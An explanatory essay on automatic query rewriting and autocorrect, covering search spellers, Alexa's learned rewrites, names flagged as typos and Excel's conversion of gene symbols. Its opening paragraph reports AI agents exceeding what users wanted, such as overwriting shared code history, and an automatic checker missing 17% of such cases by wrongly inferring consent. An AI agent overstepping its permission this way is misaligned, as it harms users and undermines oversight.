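The automatic checker avoids fatigue, but it also has to infer what the user meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the change's history on a shared server.

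### Testing a speller without overrides

Instead of relying on overrides, engineers can run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a system and comparing what they do. Google did this with a program that corrects misheard voice searches, described in *Mondegreen* (2021). The program proposed a correction for 1.76% of queries. Among these queries, users refined 7.1% fewer, and clicks leading to a longer visit rose by 9.5%. Overall clicks and abandoned searches did not change significantly.

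*GUIDE* (2026), a paper on correcting Chinese queries, reports that in an A/B test, a new corrector reduced misspellings among recommended queries from 2.01% to 0.40%, and people searched 0.12% more. Neither figure measures how often the corrector changed queries that were already correct, although the paper warns that in recommendations, such changes often do more harm than missed typos.

A/B tests also take days or weeks, and every version needs its own group of users. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) showed how to test many versions of a speller using one set of records. The speller, part of a commercial search engine, generated several possible rewrites of a query, and the engine could search for more than one and merge the results. Human judges were of limited use in choosing between the rewrites, because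 a judge who sees "CCN" can't know whether the user meant that or "CNN".

For a small share of users, the engine chose partly at random. It always used the speller's top candidate, and it included each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which was higher for candidates with better scores. For every search, it recorded four things:

- x, the query and its candidate rewrites
- a, the set of candidates it used
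- p<sub>a</sub>, the probability of choosing that set
- r<sub>a</sub>, a reward based on the user's clicks

Now suppose an engineer wants to know how well a different rule, π, would have worked. The engineer finds the searches in which the random choice happened to match the choice π would have made, and calculates:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ r<sub>a</sub> × I(π(x) = a) / p<sub>a</sub>

Here n is the number of searches, and I is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Dividing by the probability makes up for the searches in which the engine could have made π's choice but didn't. If the engine had a one-in-five chance of making a choice, each reward that followed it counts five times.

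In this invented example, an engineer wants to test a rule that always includes the correction. A search earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks a useful result and 0 otherwise.

| Correction | Searches | Chance of including it | Times included | Rewards | Rewards ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ccn" to "cnn" | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 120 | 150 |
| "umecka" to "umcka" | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 400 |

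The estimate is (150 + 400) / 1,000, or 0.55. Averaging the 500 searches that included a correction gives 200 / 500, or 0.40, which is too low because "ccn" makes up 80% of those searches but only half of all searches, and its correction succeeds less often.

Li and colleagues collected about 15 million results pages in one week in late 2013. During the same week, they ran another selection rule on live users and compared its actual performance with the estimate from the random data. The estimate closely matched the actual performance on every measure they report, including the daily click rate, and was much more accurate than the simple average.

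Li and colleagues then used similar data to train a new rule for choosing rewrites. In a two-week A/B test, it did significantly better than the existing rule. For example, it corrected "umecka and zinc", a search about cold remedies, to "umcka and zinc", where the old rule had searched only for the misspelling. They kept their main measure secret for business reasons and did not report the size of the improvement, so readers cannot tell how much users gained.

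The method gives less reliable estimates for unlikely choices, because a few rewards are weighted heavily. Mistakes in the recorded probabilities can also badly distort the estimates. If the engine records 0.1 when the true probability was 0.2, every reward from that choice counts twice as much as it should. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often each choice appeared with how often it should have, and such checks exposed problems in earlier versions of their data.

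The method also cannot evaluate a choice that the engine never made. Every user received results for the top candidate, so the data could not show whether some users would have been better off without that candidate. This was a sensible way to protect users from bad results, but it left out an important test for over-correction.

### What clicks cannot show

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of whether people found what they wanted. In an example from *Addressing People's Information Needs*, someone who searches for "weather Beijing" on Bing can read the forecast on the results page without clicking anything. Awadallah, Shi and colleagues point out in *Beyond Clicks* that people may be satisfied without clicking, or click and still not be satisfied.

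The user's next query can help distinguish these cases. Huang and Efthimiadis studied about 36 million AOL search queries in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*. When people made a small spelling change to their last query, they typically did so within 22 seconds, whereas they typically waited about 40 minutes before making an unrelated query. A quick, similar second query therefore suggests that the first one failed. But this sign is not always clear. Someone who searches for "american airlines" and then "delta airlines" may be comparing fares, or may have finished with one airline and moved on to the other.

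Both signals are weakest when a user doesn't realize anything has gone wrong. The person looking for the company Aiprt might give up without searching again. Someone looking for an obscure person might click a page about a better-known person with a similar name, and the engine would record a success. An average reward can also hide a conflict between users. Adding results for "CNN" may help most people who type "CCN" while pushing down the results the others wanted.

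Huang and Efthimiadis recommend supplementing query logs with surveys and user studies. A search company could ask a small random sample of users, soon after a correction, whether the corrected query was what they had meant. If 8% said no while only 2% of all users had clicked "search instead", people would be overriding about a quarter of the mistakes. The same question would work for silent changes, though the company would first have to tell those users what it had changed.

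## Learning silent rewrites from users who repeat themselves

Silent rewrites produce no overrides to count, but users often rephrase requests that have failed. Amazon used these second attempts to learn which requests Alexa, its voice assistant, should rewrite.

When someone speaks to Alexa, one program turns the sound into text and another works out from the text what the person wants. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a rewriting program that Amazon placed between the two. It looks up the text in a table and, if it finds an entry, passes on the replacement. "Play maj and dragons", which Alexa has misheard, becomes "play imagine dragons". The table also covers users' own mistakes, so "play island ninety point five" becomes "play island ninety eight point five".

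Alexa makes these changes without asking. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that asking for confirmation each time would be "an added friction", when their aim was to reduce friction. This argument is stronger for a speaker than for a search engine, because a results page can show a "did you mean" link beside the results, while a speaker that asks a question has to wait for the answer before it plays anything.

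However, the argument against asking users about a rewrite doesn't apply to telling them about it. Alexa already names many of the songs it plays, as in "Here's Lever by The Mavis's, starting now". This helps a listener notice a wrong song, but it doesn't reveal that Alexa changed the request, and Alexa has no equivalent of "search instead". The table matches exact wording, so a user who repeats the same words will normally get the same rewrite.

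### From failed requests to rewrites

Amazon built the table from three months of anonymized records covering millions of customers. The program divided the records into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the one before. It then reduced each request to an interpretation, made up of a subject area, an action and any names. "Play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" have the same interpretation, so the program could count them together.

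A session counts as a failure if the user interrupts with a word such as "stop", or gives up after Alexa says it can't find something. Every other session counts as a success. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* gives the example of a song that plays for a substantial time. But a person who puts up with the wrong song also leaves no sign of failure, so these successes are as uncertain as corrections that nobody overrides. A successful session can also count as a failure, such as when someone stops the right song because the phone is ringing.

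The program combines the sessions into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. Each step is an interpretation, and the chance of moving from one to another is the share of times that users at the first went next to the second. Success and failure are "absorbing" states, where the session ends.

Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions in which Alexa heard "Despicable Me" as "stickable me":

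1. Song "stickable me" → the same again → songs from "stickable me" → album "despicable me" → success
2. Song "stickable me" → failure
3. Song "stickable me" → album "stickable me" → album "despicable me" → success

Users moved on from the song "stickable me" four times: once to the same interpretation, once to the "songs from" version, once to the album version and once to failure. Each step therefore has a probability of 1/4. None led directly to success, so the original request has a success rate of 0.

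Let x be the chance that someone who starts there eventually succeeds with "despicable me". They have a 1/4 chance of returning to the start and a 2/4 chance of taking a step that always leads to "despicable me":

x = (1/4)x + 2/4, so x = 2/3

Since 2/3 is greater than 0, the program learns to replace "stickable me" with "despicable me". More generally, it scores every request t that users reached after starting from request s:

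score of t = P(success immediately after t) × expected number of visits to t, starting from s

It chooses the request with the highest score, and makes no change if that is s itself.

This method learns what people settle for, which may not be what they wanted. It turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have failed for part of the three months, so people asked for something similar instead. The method also turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs", because users who try many ways of asking often end up with a very general request.

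### Measured benefits and the cost of mistakes

In a hand check of 5,679 rewrites, 93.4% were accurate. Three months after release, Amazon compared each rewrite with leaving the request unchanged, and counted those that were significantly better or worse. There were 11.8 better rewrites for each worse one, so about one in 13 of the rewrites with a significant effect was worse than the original request. Amazon Science describes a ratio of 12 valid substitutions to each invalid one as "a trade-off worth making".

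In a live test lasting over two weeks, rewriting reduced defects by more than 30% compared with no rewriting. A defect here is a response that a separate machine-learning model classifies as having left the user dissatisfied.

*A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, describes a later and broader version that rewrote about 5.3% of requests over six weeks. Amazon randomly left 2% of the requests selected for rewriting unchanged, and the rewritten ones had about 18% fewer defects than these. On a sample of 20,000 requests, human annotators found a reduction of 17.1%, close to the model's estimate of 19.8%. The agreement is reassuring, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often have to guess what the user meant.

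Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what Alexa is doing. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that users notice only 10% of silent mistakes and need 5 clicks to undo each one they notice. If an unnoticed mistake does 50 clicks' worth of harm, the average mistake does 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.5 clicks' worth. Silent rewriting that is wrong 6.6% of the time then does about 3.0 clicks' worth of harm per rewrite. If an unnoticed mistake does only 5 clicks' worth of harm, that figure falls to 0.33. A spoken question that everyone must answer might take about 1 click's worth of effort. Silent rewriting is probably better for songs, but not necessarily for shopping or door locks, which Alexa can also handle.

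Amazon also filtered the table by comparing how often each rewrite and the original request caused friction. It dropped a rewrite if it did significantly worse at the 1% level, so a rewrite stayed unless there was strong evidence that the user's own words worked better.

### Rewrites that distort their own evidence

Once Alexa starts rewriting requests, people react to how it handles the rewritten request instead of their own words. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can mislead the program in two ways, depending on how the data represents a rewrite.

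If the data doesn't record rewrites, a good rewrite can cause its own removal. Suppose Alexa often mishears a request for Lorde's song "Team" as "play theme". Users rephrase it, and the program learns to substitute "play team by lorde". Users now get the right song and stop rephrasing, but the data shows only satisfied users saying "play theme". The program therefore drops the substitution as unnecessary. The failures return, and the program has to learn the rewrite again.

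If the data instead records every rewrite as another step in the conversation, a bad rewrite can make a working request look faulty. Suppose "play la da dee" works until Alexa starts changing it to "play lady". Users then have to say "play la da dee by cody simpson". In the data, "play la da dee" now leads to a failure and another attempt, so it seems to need rewriting. The program may take a long time to recover, or may never recover.

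A visible override would avoid some of this confusion. A user who clicks "search instead" is clearly rejecting the correction, but when an Alexa user says "stop", the program has to determine whether the original request or the rewrite was at fault.

The repair keeps both versions of the session in the Markov chain and gives them different weights. When a user makes a request, Alexa rewrites it, and the user then makes another request, the chain contains three links:

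- from the original request to the rewrite, with weight α
- from the rewrite to the next request, with weight β = α × ρ
- from the original request directly to the next one, with weight γ = 1 − αβ

α is the estimated probability that rewriting works better than leaving the request alone. If 8 of 10 rewritten requests succeeded and only 2 of 10 unchanged ones did, α would be above 0.99. ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the next request looks or sounds like the rewrite, because this suggests that the user is still trying to get the same thing.

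These invented values show how the weights work:

| | α | ρ | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrite | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Bad rewrite | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.997 |

The good rewrite stays in the chain and gets credit for its success, while the bad one almost disappears from it. As a result, "play la da dee" leads directly to "play la da dee by cody simpson", and the program can learn the correct rewrite from the user's second attempt.

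In tests, the new model identified requests that needed a rewrite with recall 47 percentage points higher and precision 18 points higher than the old model. When Ponnusamy and colleagues repeatedly retrained both models on new feedback, the new one improved while the old one got worse. In nearly six weeks of live testing in six languages, the new model reduced defects relative to the baseline by 22.7% (German) to 31.2% (French).

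These figures measure satisfaction, which can differ from getting what you asked for. In one of the Spanish examples, the model changes a request for "feliz cumpleaños" by the singer Alejandro Fernández to "las mañanitas", a different birthday song. Most people may well have wanted that song, or it may have been the closest one available, and a low defect rate is consistent with both.

### What a minimum number of customers means for rare requests

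Three sessions were enough for the "Despicable Me" example, but in practice Amazon required a larger, unpublished minimum number of customers and interactions before learning a pattern. A minimum makes the probabilities more reliable and keeps requests that very few people make out of the table. This protects those requests from over-correction, but it also prevents Alexa from learning to repair them when it mishears them.

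The protection fails if a rare request has the same wording as a common mistake. For example, 100 people might say the same words. Forty want an obscure song and get it. The other 60 want a hit with a similar name, so they rephrase the request and succeed. The hit scores 0.6 and the obscure song 0.4, so Alexa starts playing the hit for everyone, including the 40 people who wanted the obscure song. The rewrite lowers the share of failed first attempts from 60% to 40%, so the filter won't remove it. Requiring a minimum number of customers doesn't help either, since all 100 count towards it.

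The filter is also slow for uncommon requests. If a rewrite doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%, Amazon would need about 170 uses with the rewrite and another 170 without it to detect the change at the 1% significance level. An uncommon request might take months to reach that number.

In their 2022 paper, Ponnusamy and colleagues admit that the model handles rare or highly personal rewrites poorly, because it follows whichever group is more common at the time. They do not consider this a serious problem in practice, since other programs can provide personalized rewrites. They are more concerned about a popular rewrite that suddenly becomes wrong. Outweighing its past success would take a great deal of negative feedback, and many customers could have a bad experience in the meantime.

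A learned rewrite can become outdated. Alexa might learn to interpret "play Fearless" as a request for Taylor Swift's song, just before another artist has a hit with the same title. Liu and colleagues describe a safeguard that treats the original request, each possible rewrite and a question to the user as competing options, and records how often each has succeeded. For every new request, it uses that record to draw a random but plausible success rate for each option, then chooses the option with the highest rate. An option with little evidence has a wide range of plausible rates, so the system still tries it occasionally. This lets the system return to the user's original words if a rewrite stops working.

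This safeguard also brings back the confirmation that the 2020 design tried to avoid, since Alexa can ask "Did you mean play Staring at the Sun?" and wait for a yes. In interactions that went wrong, though, only 4.5% of the feedback came from answers to Alexa's questions, while about 93% was implicit, such as rephrasing.

Liu and colleagues also added methods that can rewrite a request nobody has rephrased before. One searches for similar requests that succeeded, and another uses a language model to write a request that no user may ever have made. These methods can help people whose requests are too rare for the Markov chain to rewrite, but they can also wrongly change rare requests that the Markov chain would not have changed.

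### Personalized rewriting

A person's own history can help when there are too few other people to learn from. An early Amazon system, described in *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020), used each customer's past requests as "memories". It could also change part of a memory, producing "set the laundry room to white" for a user who had previously asked only for yellow.

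*Personalized Search-based Query Rewrite System for Conversational AI* (Cho, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that keeps an index of up to 100 successful requests from each user's previous 30 days. "Turn on the moon" could mean Beethoven's "Moonlight Sonata" for one person and a lamp called "the moon lamp" for another. The system finds the ten past requests most similar to the new one in wording and sound, ranks them, and uses the best one if its score is high enough.

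Cho and colleagues' improvements raised precision by about 14% over an earlier personalized system, and the new system proposed a rewrite about 2.6 times as often. They give only relative figures, so readers cannot tell how many rewrites were wrong. The test included only failed requests that the user later rephrased, and the successful version was always in the user's index, so the results don't show how often the system would change a request that was already right. In one of their successful examples, the system changes a request for the weather in "Wharton beach", in Australia, to "Boynton beach", in Florida, where the user often checked the forecast. The same rewrite would be a mistake if the user were planning a trip to Australia.

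In *PAIGE*, Biś, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested this difference between old and new wishes. Their model combines a user's history with other people's requests and facts about songs and artists. They compared it with a model that used only the text of the request. The table shows how often each model's first choice was right when choosing from millions of requests by all users.

| Test cases | Text only | PAIGE |
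|---|---|---|
| All failed requests | 28.3% | 40.8% |
| User had made the intended request before | 28.9% | 43.4% |
| Intended request was new to the user | 25.7% | 28.5% |

Personalization helped a lot when people wanted something they had asked for before, but improved accuracy by less than three percentage points when they wanted something new. The last row covers only entertainment, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

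For requests that users had made before, limiting the choice to each user's past requests had an even larger effect. It raised the text-only model's accuracy from 28.9% to 78.0%, and PAIGE's to 82.1%. But a system restricted this way can never choose something the user has not asked for before.

Liu and colleagues report that the search method combining personal histories with everyone's requests reduced defects by 13% in live use. Personalization can therefore help people with unusual but consistent tastes. However, they first need to make some successful requests, which is harder for people Alexa often mishears. Cho and colleagues name dialect as one cause of failed requests.

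### Alexa after the move to language models

In 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that it describes as "rebuilt from the ground up" around large language models. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* reports that Alexa+ later became available throughout the United States.

Amazon staff explained the new design in a conference talk (Kazuya published an automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). A language model first selects the specialized program, or "expert", that should handle the request, then chooses an operation and fills in details such as the time of a reminder. The speakers called this a complete rearchitecture and did not mention query rewriting. That is weak evidence that Amazon has abandoned the old table, since a short talk leaves a lot out. Amazon does not seem to have said publicly whether Alexa+ still uses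 the table.

The older Alexa is also still in use. *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (mobiFlip, 2026) describes how a German user with several Alexa devices turned Alexa+ off after a week. Any rewrites in the older system may therefore still affect some customers.

Alexa+ still infers what people mean. The conference speakers gave the example of someone who remarks that it is dark and wants the lights on. Amazon says Alexa+ learns preferences by matching common patterns and "occasionally asking to confirm" them. To save time, it can also act on a quick guess from a smaller model before a more accurate one finishes. The engineers allow this only for harmless or reversible operations, which is sensible because the second model may produce a different result.

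Without a separate rewriting step, these inferences may be harder to inspect. The old system produced a sentence that Amazon could compare with the user's words or read back to the user. *PersonalAlign* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate software for people, describes having a language model rewrite a vague instruction using the user's past records, but proposes personalizing the agent's actions directly instead, partly to avoid the extra step. This gives finer control over what the agent does, but leaves no rewritten instruction to show the user.

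Chatbot developers are also exploring what they can learn from users who repeat themselves. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a language model uses the user's next message to revise an unsatisfactory answer, and the revisions become training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations, but was a noisy signal to learn from. A user who asks for a shorter answer may be complaining about the first one, or may have liked it and want a version to paste into an email.

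## Rare intentions and unusual names

Alexa's rewrites follow the majority, as most automatic corrections do. Such a rule can reduce total effort while leaving a few people with nearly all of the effort that remains. Suppose 1,000 people type the same words, but 970 mean something common and 30 mean something rare, and the system can't tell them apart. This table uses the illustrative values from the earlier cost model, in clicks.

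| | Cost to each of the 970 | Cost to each of the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested reinterpretation | 1 | 0 | 970 |
| Disclosed reinterpretation | 0.05 | 11.65 | 398 |
| Silent reinterpretation | 0 | 45.5 | 1,365 |

Disclosed reinterpretation has by far the lowest total of lost clicks. Compared with a suggestion, it saves 970 of the 1,000 people 0.95 of a click each. The other 30 would lose nothing with a suggestion, but here they lose an average of 11.65 clicks each, which makes up 88% of the total. Of those 30, 24 notice the change and lose about 2 clicks each, while six miss it and lose about 50 each, or three-quarters of all lost clicks between them.

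### Should the total decide?

The best argument for going by the total number of clicks is that the same person is in the majority on some requests and in the minority on others. Someone who makes 1,000 requests like these over several years, and means the rare thing 30 times, needs 398 clicks under disclosed reinterpretation and 970 under suggestions. That person would choose disclosed reinterpretation for themselves, so using it doesn't sacrifice one person's interests for another's.

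The argument fails for people who often mean the rare thing, perhaps because of their name or job. If someone means it in 200 of 1,000 such requests, they have to make 2,370 clicks with disclosed reinterpretation and 800 with suggestions. The earlier limit of 7.5% wrong changes therefore applies to each person separately, and a designer who checks only the average across all users will miss the people who exceed it.

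Someone who judges the designs by total clicks can reply that suggestions impose a click on 970 people to spare 30. The automatic change saves the 970 about 922 clicks in total, while the 30 lose about 350. To reject the change as unfair, a designer has to count each click the minority loses as worth more than 2.6 clicks the majority saves. That weight isn't outlandish, since six people who each lose 50 clicks may give up on what they were doing, while hardly anyone notices saving one. But the designer still has to choose the weight, because it can't be calculated from the click counts.

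Some people reject this kind of weighing. The law professor Rashmi Dyal-Chand, quoted on autocorrect and names in *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet* (Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), holds that everyone has "a right to full and equal use of these technologies". On this view, the clicks saved by the majority do not make up for a tool that works badly for the minority. Taken strictly, such a right might require switching autocorrect off, because no corrector makes equally few mistakes with every name. A more practical reading is that companies should measure errors separately for different groups and remove the ones they can.

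The two answers also conflict less often than the example suggests. If an unnoticed mistake does more than about 145 clicks' worth of harm, suggestions have the lower total as well. A designer can often reduce the harm from a mistake instead of choosing between the groups. If the page also keeps some results for the original words, as Google's did in 2009, the harm from an unnoticed change might fall from 50 clicks to 5. That would reduce the harm to each of the 30 to 2.65 clicks and the total to 128. The total seems a fair guide when the minority keeps changing, but a poor one when the same people are harmed every time.

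### Names that software treats as mistakes

Unusual names are a clear case in which wrong guesses affect the same people every time. In the earlier surname example, the best guess depended on whose searches the system had counted, so a person whose name is outnumbered in that count will get the wrong guess whenever the name comes up. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) reports this pattern in a test on Wikipedia articles. At one setting, the program's most common false corrections included "Riddle" to "Middle", "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Lucia" to "Lucian". A name that occurs once in an article tends to occur many times, and the program tended to miscorrect either all of its occurrences or none.

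A spellchecker underlines a name it doesn't recognize in red but leaves it as typed, while autocorrect replaces it. Campaign Canada reports that autocorrect changed the title of a series of children's plays by the journalist and playwright Prajwala Dixit from The Tales of Dwipa to The Tales of Dwight. It also changed Hari to Harold, and Prajwala to "peanut".

The British campaign I Am Not A Typo checked names given to at least three children in England and Wales against Microsoft Word's English (UK) dictionary. The dictionary flagged 5,492 of 13,532 names (41%) as misspelled, according to Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*. In a second test, on babies born in 2023, the figure was 43%, MadTech Mag (2025) reported. In Northern Ireland, the dictionaries flagged more than half of the boys' names from 2022 and 36% of the girls' names, according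 to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024).

Each name on the list counts once in these shares, whether three babies received it or 3,000. The share of children affected is probably much lower. Zaviyar, the most common flagged boys' name in 2023, went to 156 babies.

Still, the dictionary left out more than the rarest names. It flagged Esmae, which 2,328 girls received between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which had 36 occurrences in the same period. The campaign emphasises this comparison, which is a little unfair because most Nigels are adults and people write about them too. The flagging of Welsh names such as Seren and Osian is better evidence of the problem. Cambrian News' *Correct autocorrect Microsoft adds Welsh names to dictionaries thanks to campaign* notes that these names were common in a part of the country the dictionary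 was meant to serve. By 2025 the dictionary accepted Dua, Keir and Rishi, which led the campaign to ask whether technology companies were favouring "the famous over the numerous", as a corrector based on how often people type each word would.

The campaign also commissioned a survey from the polling company Censuswide. Of UK adults, 41% said that autocorrect had changed their name or that software had flagged it as incorrect. (The match with the share of names flagged in the first test is a coincidence.) Among people aged 16 to 24, the figure was 62%. Of those affected, 61% (about a quarter of all adults) felt negatively about it, and one in ten called the technology racist. The question didn't separate changed names from underlined ones, so the survey can't show how many people had the worse experience of a changed name. The campaign also stood to benefit from a high figure.

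Even so, the answers are a problem for the cost model. In the example of 1,000 people, a suggestion did the minority no harm because they could ignore it. But many people are evidently bothered by a red line under their own name. In *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Jayaraman (2024) writes that labelling a name as a mistake can be "profoundly invalidating". A suggestion can therefore do some harm, though it is still much better than a substitution because it leaves the name unchanged.

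### Microsoft's response

Microsoft had been working on names before the British campaign succeeded. The Canadian group Elimin8Hate had compiled a list of Asian names that software often flagged, and Jayaraman reports that Microsoft's speller already recognized three out of four of them. The company added the rest. It is odd that the speller recognized most of the names on a list of flagged names, but one likely explanation is that Microsoft has several spellers. The University of Portsmouth's *Managing autocorrect and spellcheck in Microsoft 365* warns that each app combines a cloud service, its own dictionary and sometimes Windows settings, so a change in one app may not reach another.

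Microsoft agreed to change its UK dictionaries in December 2025, after 18 months of campaigning, according to *I Am Not A Typo*, the campaign's Purpose Awards entry. The company added hundreds of names, made its apps more consistent, and improved the pattern matching that spots likely names missing from the dictionaries. When the campaign repeated its test, Microsoft's apps flagged only 2% of names.

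This is a big improvement, but the test probably overstates it. Microsoft used the official register of baby names as its guide, and the campaign took its test names from the same register. The result is therefore weak evidence about surnames, names given to fewer than three babies, or the names of people who moved to Britain as adults. Those names depend on the pattern matching, which nobody seems to have tested separately. Jayaraman concedes that no dictionary can capture every name.

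A speller that accepts more names also misses more typing errors. The register includes Finnley and Teddie, so a speller that accepts them will not flag either one when someone meant to type Finley or Teddy. For a red underline, this tradeoff seems worthwhile, because missing one typo does less harm than marking a child's name as an error throughout their life.

The campaign says many other companies' products still fall short. Autocorrect is also spreading. In the same month that it agreed to change the dictionaries, Microsoft began adding autocorrect to the message box in Teams, its workplace chat program, and switched it on by default. Microsoft says the feature corrects commonly misspelled words, so most names may be safe, but if it mistakes a name for one of those words, it will change the name instead of underlining it in red.

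### Names in translation and language models

Microsoft's speller failed mostly because its list of names was incomplete. Newer systems don't use a list, but they also treat names unequally. Sandoval and colleagues put first names from New York birth records into 16 English sentences, such as "Pleased to meet you, [name]". They had Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and an open-source system translate each sentence into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and back. A name counted as correct only if it came back unchanged.

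The errors were often reinterpretations of an unfamiliar name as an ordinary word. "Journee is a British poet" came back from Spanish as "Girls are a British poet". After allowing for differences between systems, languages and sentences, Sandoval and colleagues found that the odds of a correct result were 0.69 times as high for names associated with Black women as for names associated with white men, and 0.62 times as high for names associated with Hispanic women. If a system got 80% of the white men's names right, it would get about 73% of the Black women's names and 71% of the Hispanic women's names right.

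The method doesn't show whether an error happened in translating the name into the other language or in translating it back, and two errors could cancel out, so the true error rates may be higher. It also counts any change as a mistake, although some people do use a different form of their name in another language. The systems tested were from 2023. But a user who sends someone an Arabic translation they can't read themselves has no way to notice that the name has become a noun.

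Large language models begin to treat names differently when they break text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example that a model might store "Emily" as one token but have to assemble "Emilee" from "Emi" and "lee". The paper checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 model families. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12.

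Nayeem and Rafiei then looked at 7,469 of the more common names. Among names associated with white people, 47% had a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 46% of those associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders and 18% of those associated with Black people. Men's names were about twice as likely as women's to have one. Differences remained after they adjusted for how common and how long the names were, so rarity doesn't fully explain them. They also found that, in three models, names with their own token led to different internal associations with qualities such as competence and trustworthiness than similar names without one.

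This is not evidence that the models miscorrect names. A model can spell "Emilee" correctly from two tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not see how often each name appeared in the training data, and this frequency may explain both how the names are split into tokens and the associations. But their study does undermine the idea that a language model has an equally good grasp of every name it can spell.

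### How Excel turned genes into dates

The best-documented case of software changing what a minority of users meant to enter involves genes. Biologists refer to each gene by a short symbol, and some of these symbols look like dates. With its usual settings, Microsoft Excel changes MARCH1 to 1-Mar and SEPT2 to 2-Sep. It also reads the E in another kind of identifier, such as 2310009E13, as scientific notation and turns the whole identifier into a very large number.

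Excel's guess is a good one for most spreadsheet users. Someone who types MARCH1 into a household budget almost certainly means a date. Geneticists are like the 30 people in the example, except that the same geneticists are in the minority every time they open a list of genes. The change is also nearly silent, because Excel gives no notice and the date, though visible, may be in one of thousands of cells.

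Researchers first described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) measured how common it had become. They wrote a program to search 35,175 Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then checked the suspicious files by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with lists of genes, 704 (19.6%) contained conversion errors. The share was above 20% in some of the most prestigious journals, including Nature and Nature Genetics, and still 13.8% in the journal that had published the original warning.

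The 19.6% is a share of papers, and a paper counts if Excel converted even one gene symbol. Affected files had about 24 converted symbols on average, so most genes in a long list would have been fine. The errors were easy to miss, but anyone who looked could have found them easily. Ziemann and colleagues came across several of them in the first few lines of a file, which suggested to them that nobody had reviewed those files properly.

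In most of the 987 affected files, a reader could work out the original symbol from another column, such as the gene's position in the genome. In 166 files there was no such column, so anyone who had only the file could not reverse the change. Researchers often reuse these lists, and the people most likely to be harmed were those who downloaded one later, with no record of what the first researcher had typed into Excel. The first researcher would have had to override the change years before it caused harm, and had no reason to check for it.

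Excel could have avoided this without a sophisticated model of its users. To find lists of genes, Ziemann and colleagues' program checked the first 20 rows of each column and flagged the column as a possible gene list if five or more contained gene symbols. The researchers found only ten false alarms when they checked by hand. A spreadsheet program could have applied a similar rule before changing a cell, or converted fewer entries. Google Sheets did not convert any of the gene names the researchers tried, and the names stayed intact when they opened the saved file in Excel.

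In 2020 the scientists gave in and renamed the genes. MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 (Gizmodo, *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes*, 2023). The new symbols protect new data but can't repair old files, and anyone searching the literature now has to know both names. Renaming also works only for genes, since no one would propose that people change their names to suit autocorrect. Sandoval and colleagues cite research on how teachers who mispronounce or anglicize names put pressure on students to make their names easier for others.

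Microsoft added a way to switch the conversion off in 2023, 19 years after the first report. Excel users can now clear a box labelled "Convert continuous letters and numbers to a date". Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* lists three other conversions that users can stop, including the removal of leading zeros and the one that damaged identifiers containing an E. But as Office Watch noted, all of the conversions remain on by default. Geneticists therefore have to find the setting to avoid a conversion that is convenient for most users.

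### Who has to do the work

A personal dictionary relies on the user to add a word once, after which it should not be corrected again. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), about Google's phone keyboard, describes people training their keyboards by undoing wrong corrections and adding words as they go. Adding one word on one phone takes little effort, but the work grows with every app that keeps its own dictionary. A bigger problem with names is that they are mostly typed by other people. Prajwala Dixit can add "Prajwala" to her own phone's dictionary, but if 50 colleagues write to her, all 50 have to add it too, and each has less reason to bother than she does. Personalized rewriting, which learns from a user's own history, has the same limit.

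Exact-match modes, such as quotation marks around a search term, also leave the work to the user, who must do it for each request. In Excel, a user can type an apostrophe or a space before an entry, or format the cells as text in advance. According to Microsoft's *Stop automatically changing numbers to dates*, users still need workarounds like these for an entry such as 12/2, because they can't switch off its conversion to 2-Dec. The effort is small compared with the 11.65 clicks in the example. But the user has to foresee the mistake, and people who have never had a gene name turn into a date don't know they need an apostrophe.

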